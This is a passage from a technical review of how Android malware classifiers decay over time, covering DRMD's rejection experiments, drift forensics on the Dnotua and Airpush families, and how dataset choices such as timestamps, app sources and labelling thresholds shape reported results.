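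$$R_{\text{reject}}=\begin{cases}-c-10R_L & \text{if } R_L\ge 0\\ -c-0.1R_L & \text{if } R_L<0\end{cases}$$

For a malicious app from month six, with $c=0$, the agent receives a reward of 30 for detecting it and −30 for missing it. Rejecting the app gives a reward of 3 if the agent would otherwise have missed it and −300 if it would otherwise have detected it.

Rejecting is never the best action under this formula, because switching to the other label always scores higher. If the more likely label is wrong, switching earns 30 and rejecting earns 3. If it is right, switching loses 30 and rejecting loses 300. An agent that had learned these rewards perfectly would never reject anything, so DRMD's rejections must come from its imperfect learning. Only experiments can show whether those rejections are still useful.

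McFadden and colleagues ran those experiments on the Transcendent dataset and on Hypercube, a collection of 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023. They tested each dataset with two feature sets, one of 10,000 Drebin features and the other Ramda, which has 379. They compared DRMD with the best of three conventionally trained classifiers: Drebin, DeepDrebin and DRMD's own network.

| Setting | DRMD's average AUT gain, in points | Standard deviation |
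|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 5.18 | 5.44 |
| With rejection | 14.49 | 12.86 |
| With rejection and active learning | 10.06 | 10.81 |

The first average comes from only four comparisons, of which three were gains of between 5 and 11 points and one was a loss of 3.70 points. Much of the gain with rejection comes from Ramda features, on which the other classifiers did badly.

The paper's matching of rejection rates also widens the gap. In one experiment on Hypercube with Ramda features, DRMD rejected about 655 apps a month and led by 40 AUT points. The best rival had an AUT of 33.9 with no rejection, but 11.1 when it had to reject as many apps as DRMD did. An operator would have switched rejection off for that classifier, which would have cut DRMD's lead to about 17 points.

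DRMD can also retrain on the apps it rejects, once analysts have labelled them, but this works only if it rejects enough apps. On the Transcendent dataset with Drebin features, it rejected between 3 and 16 apps a month, depending on the cost, and its results ranged from a gain of 0.36 points to a loss of 3.91. Adding other uncertain apps to reach a set number of labels each month solved this problem for small labelling budgets. With 400 labels a month, DRMD scored 7 to 11 points below the best conventional classifier. It also scored lower on Hypercube with Drebin features when there was no updating and little or no rejection.

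### Rejecting apps or learning from them

The DRMD experiments also allow a direct comparison between rejection and retraining. The AUT scores below are for the Transcendent dataset with Drebin features. In these runs, DRMD had no reject action of its own, and at the end of each month every classifier rejected its least certain predictions.

| Labels for retraining, per month | Rejections per month | DRMD | Best conventional classifier |
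|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| 0 | 400 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| 400 | 0 | 73.4 | 81.6 |
| 400 | 400 | 77.5 | 74.6 |

Labeling 50 samples a month helped far more than rejecting 400, partly because the rejections relied on the classifiers' own uncertainty, which had also worked poorly in the Transcendent experiments. Conformal evaluation would probably have done better.

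Even so, the comparison favours retraining. Transcendent's evaluators rejected about 800 apps a month on nearly the same data, and the approximate TCE reached an AUT of 0.829 on the predictions it accepted. The best conventional classifier reached 0.816 with 400 labels a month and no rejections. An operator whose analysts already examine hundreds of rejected apps a month therefore has good reason to retrain on the labels they produce.

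## Why the classifiers decayed, and how far the test data shaped the answer

An operator can restore a classifier by retraining it without learning why it decayed. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan, Pierazzi and colleagues looked for the cause in the Transcendent dataset, where earlier papers had measured the decay without explaining it.

### Comparing the classifier with an oracle

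The method sets the ageing classifier beside an "oracle", a model that has also trained on some apps from the month under test.

1. Train a base model on the first six months of data. The team used Drebin.
2. Split the apps of each later month in half. One half tests all the models. The other half joins the oracle's training data. A second oracle gets only the malware from that half.
3. Subtract the base model's F1 from the first oracle's. A wide gap means that the month contains something learnable that the base model lacks.
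4. Among the months in which the oracle is ahead, pick the three with the sharpest increase in the gap over the previous month.
5. Sort the malware that the oracle caught and the base model missed by family.
6. Compare the weights that the two models give to the features of those missed apps.

The fourth step picks the months $t$ with the largest increase in the gap, $d(t)-d(t-1)$, where the gap is $d(t)=F_1(\text{oracle})_t-F_1(\text{base})_t$. This makes sense because a single cause can keep the gap wide for a year, and the increase shows when that cause first took effect.

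Family names came from VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, and a tool that reconciles the engines' different names. The dataset contained 177 families. Chow and colleagues kept the five largest, after checking that performance fell in much the same way on the reduced data. Four of them (Dowgin, Kuguo, Revmob and Airpush) push advertising. The fifth, Dnotua, is "riskware", which may steal network information or install other apps.

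### A new family and a changing one

Changes in goodware contributed little to the decay. An oracle given the current month's goodware and malware did about as well as one given only the malware, so goodware from early 2014 still represented later goodware well enough.

The gap widened most sharply in months 25, 31 and 52 of the test. In month 25, the malware that only the oracle caught was nearly all Airpush. In the other two months it was Dnotua and Airpush. These two families drove much of the decline, but for different reasons.

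Dnotua was absent from the six training months and first appeared in month 31. When the team added six months of Dnotua samples to the original training data, detection improved markedly. The results after those six months are better evidence of the improvement, because the model had not trained on Dnotua samples from that later period. F1 still dropped at some points, so Dnotua was not the only cause of the decay.

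Airpush was in the training data from the start. To see whether families were changing, the team trained a separate classifier on goodware and the early samples of each family, then tested it on later samples.

| Family | Recall on its own later samples |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua (trained from month 31) | 98.72% |
| Dowgin | 84.00% |
| Airpush | 51.41% |
| Kuguo | 36.78% |

Kuguo's recall is lower than Airpush's, yet Kuguo did not stand out as a cause of the decline. The results across families suggest that a training set containing both Kuguo and Dowgin covers Kuguo's later versions, since a classifier trained only on Dowgin caught 93.7% of Kuguo. By contrast, a classifier trained on any single family other than Airpush caught at most 18.99% of Airpush.

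The features followed a similar pattern. For Revmob, the address revmob.com was the most important feature in every month examined. According to the paper, only 11.27% of Revmob samples contain it; if that is right, most of the detections must depend on other features. For Airpush, most of the top five features had changed by month 31.

### Influential features that are not malicious

The base model missed Dnotua because it gave too little weight to two ordinary features, googletagmanager.com (the address of a Google tool for tracking and advertising) and a call that starts a background service. The oracle gave each more than 50 times as much weight as the base model did.

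| Feature | Dnotua | All malware | Goodware |
|---|---|---|---|
| googletagmanager.com | 88.60% | 37.15% | 39.21% |
| Call to start a service | 87.96% | 22.97% | 6.09% |

The address is slightly more common in goodware than in malware as a whole, so it doesn't indicate malice on its own. It is much more informative in combination with the other feature. The percentages imply that at least 76% of Dnotua samples contain both features, while at most about 6% of goodware does. A linear model can exploit this by giving both features high weights and relying on other features to bring harmless apps' scores back below the threshold.

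The high-weight features are therefore the ones that separate the classes in this particular collection of apps, and they may have nothing to do with the harm the malware does.

The method also needs correct labels for every month, including family names, so it works only after the fact. It leaves out the 172 smaller families, where many small changes could add up. The weights are easy to interpret only because the model is linear and its features have readable names. With a neural network, retraining an oracle for every month would take more computation, and the explanations would be less reliable.

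### New features or new combinations?

Both of the features that distinguish Dnotua already had small weights in the base model. This fits the results of *Is It Overkill?*, another 2023 paper that Pierazzi co-wrote with Chen, Zhang and colleagues. The paper examines whether detectors get worse over time because new apps contain previously unrecorded features or because familiar features appear in different proportions.

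They used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, a tenth of them malicious, and compared three versions of a neural network:

- The first trained on three months of data and never changed.
- The second retrained every month on the previous three months, but always with the 20,000 features selected at the start.
- The third retrained in the same way and also selected a new set of 20,000 features each time.

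The first version decayed, while the other two stayed at a high level for the whole period, with almost identical curves. The version with the old features was even slightly ahead in the later years, although the number of features ever seen grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any new app, but these were enough to keep that version's performance high.

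The result held with half or a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, with two kinds of support vector machine, and on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. The one exception was that adding new features improved F1 when DroidEvolver updated itself on its own pseudo-labels. With true labels, the new features made almost no difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that shifts in existing features are the dominant cause of decay. Their measurements support a slightly narrower claim, that new features add almost nothing for an operator who retrains every month with plenty of correct labels. They also tried to show that the new features didn't merely duplicate the discarded ones, by reporting an average correlation of only 0.0024 between the two groups. The low average doesn't rule this out, because even if every new feature had one perfect duplicate among the 1,495 discarded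 features, the duplicates would add less than 0.001 to the average.

The two accounts still agree, because a new family can be a new combination of old features, and a model with the right features will miss it until someone supplies labelled examples. Describing apps differently doesn't seem to avoid the problem either. In the McNdroid benchmark, Kamol and colleagues also trained support vector machines on apps' runtime behaviour and on the structure of their function calls. Average F1 fell from 0.77 at the shortest time gap to 0.29 at the longest for behaviour, and from 0.86 to 0.14 for structure.

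### Two datasets from the same years

All this depends on the test data resembling the malware that was circulating. Chow and colleagues examined that assumption in *Beyond the TESSERACT* by comparing Transcendent with APIGraph, another widely respected Android dataset. Both meet the TESSERACT constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. The table shows the AUT of F1 when a detector is trained on one year and tested on the next, averaged over the four pairs of consecutive years. MalScan analyses the network of function calls in an app, and HCC is a neural network that also learns from family names.

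| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Ramda | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Every detector does much better on APIGraph than on Transcendent. The two datasets also differ in how their malware changes over time, which the paper measures by family overlap, the share of test malware whose family already appears in the 2014 training data. New families steadily replace the old ones in Transcendent, while there is no clear trend in APIGraph. The team then tested five choices that could produce such differences.

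Transcendent dates each app by the timestamp on its code file. Attackers can forge this timestamp, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Relying on it also means that the same sampling procedure yields different malware depending on when it is run. In May 2025, the team redrew the Transcendent dataset from AndroZoo three times, keeping the original years and monthly malware counts. They drew three more versions using only apps that AndroZoo had held when the original was made. The unrestricted versions had higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018, which the team attributes to old malware resurfacing years later with its old date.

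They recommend using the date a market published the app. Dates from third parties are poor substitutes. The dates of first submission to VirusTotal, which APIGraph uses, scored between 0.13 and 0.23 against Google Play's upload dates, on a scale where 1 means identical timing.

The choice of test years can change which detector looks better. On the Transcendent dataset, Drebin's AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80 for the four pairs of years. MalScan beat it in the last pair, 0.83 to 0.80, but scored much lower in the other three. A test on 2018 alone could have made MalScan look like the better detector. The recommendation is to repeat the test over successive periods and report the mean and standard deviation of the AUT scores.

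Nearly all of the goodware in the APIGraph dataset comes from Google Play, while 82% of the malware comes from VirusShare, a malware archive, so a classifier can score well by recognising where an app came from. To measure this effect, the team collected 60,000 apps, half from Google Play and half from other markets, and ignored their dates. Drebin's F1 was 0.78 when all the apps came from Google Play. It rose to 0.90 with goodware from Google Play and malware from elsewhere, but fell to 0.08 when the test set reversed those origins.

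Transcendent has a milder version of this flaw, with 95% of its goodware but only 49% of its malware available on Google Play. Both classes should come from the same market, and a test that covers several markets should include separate results for each.

Datasets differ in how many VirusTotal engines must flag an app before it counts as malware. APIGraph requires at least 15, and Transcendent requires four. Apps with fewer detections are dropped from the data, so a high threshold tends to leave the easy cases. On APIGraph, HCC's AUT was 0.84 with the original threshold of 15, about the same with four, and 0.77 with two. Over the last 18 months of the data, lowering the threshold to two reduced AUT from 0.84 to 0.68. On Transcendent, the threshold made no significant difference over the full period.

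The team recommends a threshold of two engines for labeling an app as malware, the lowest that earlier research had found to give stable labels. This makes the sample more inclusive, but an app that only two engines flag is more likely to be a false alarm. The experiment can't separate the effect of malware that is harder to detect from the effect of less accurate labels.

Neither dataset's creators explained how they chose the number of apps to include. An existing statistical method for choosing a representative sample gave about 27,000 apps, of which only 206 were malicious, and the detectors learned almost nothing. Sampling the two classes separately raised Drebin's average AUT to 0.59, but 42% of those apps were malware. Adding goodware until malware was 10% of the total lowered the AUT to 0.43. The team recommends this last procedure, which needs 196,450 apps to cover three years.

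### Hypercube and the survey

Hypercube, the 2021–2023 dataset from the DRMD experiments, follows these recommendations. It takes all its apps from Google Play and uses upload dates and a threshold of two. HCC, the best of the five detectors, had an average AUT of 0.46 on Hypercube, compared with 0.72 on Transcendent and 0.91 on APIGraph.

This doesn't necessarily mean that detectors decay faster on recent apps. Malware that few antivirus engines recognise may be hard to detect from the first month, which would also lower AUT. Hypercube is also limited, because it doesn't cover other markets, its sampling may miss rare families, and the 10% share of malware is an assumption carried over from 2019.

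The team reviewed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets, of which 40 (95%) violated at least three of the five recommendations. The other two, the original TESSERACT dataset and Transcendent, both came from Pierazzi and his collaborators. Only seven datasets had been tested on different divisions of time.

### What this does to the forensic finding

The Transcendent dataset combines two samples, one of apps from 2014 to 2016, collected in mid-2017, and one of apps from 2017 and 2018, collected in early 2019. Dnotua appears in month 31, counting from the end of the six training months. That month is January 2017, the first in the second sample.

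The coincidence doesn't prove that Dnotua's arrival was an artefact, because a real outbreak in January 2017 would look the same. The yearly scores don't settle the question either. All five detectors did worse when trained on 2016 data and tested on 2017 data than when trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data. The first test crosses the join, but Dnotua is also new in that test, so either could explain the lower scores.

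The 2025 versions of the dataset contain more malware from familiar families in the years when Dnotua mattered. A classifier from 2014 would probably have decayed less on them, although the paper reports no detection scores for that comparison. The number of families is also uncertain. The forensic study counted 177 in Transcendent, while *Beyond the TESSERACT*, using a different naming tool, counted 492. Dnotua and Airpush explain well why a classifier failed on this sample, but they are much weaker evidence about what was happening to Android malware in general.

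The evidence that classifiers decay is stronger than the evidence for how much they decay. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A support vector machine's F1 fell from 95% on apps from the training years to 42% on apps from 2018 onwards. In a similar test on APIGraph, it fell from 82% to 66%. The two declines aren't strictly comparable because the time gaps and shares of malware differ, but APIGraph again looks like the easier test.

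An independent replication by Tegegn and Rubin (2026), *The Illusion of Success*, supports this. They ran six detectors on apps from 2011 to 2023, training on two years and testing on the next two. On AndroZoo apps, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period, and the detectors tended to do well or badly on the same periods. They also built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only the names of the packages in an app's code, which need not reflect what the code does. It performed about as well as the real detectors, and sometimes better.
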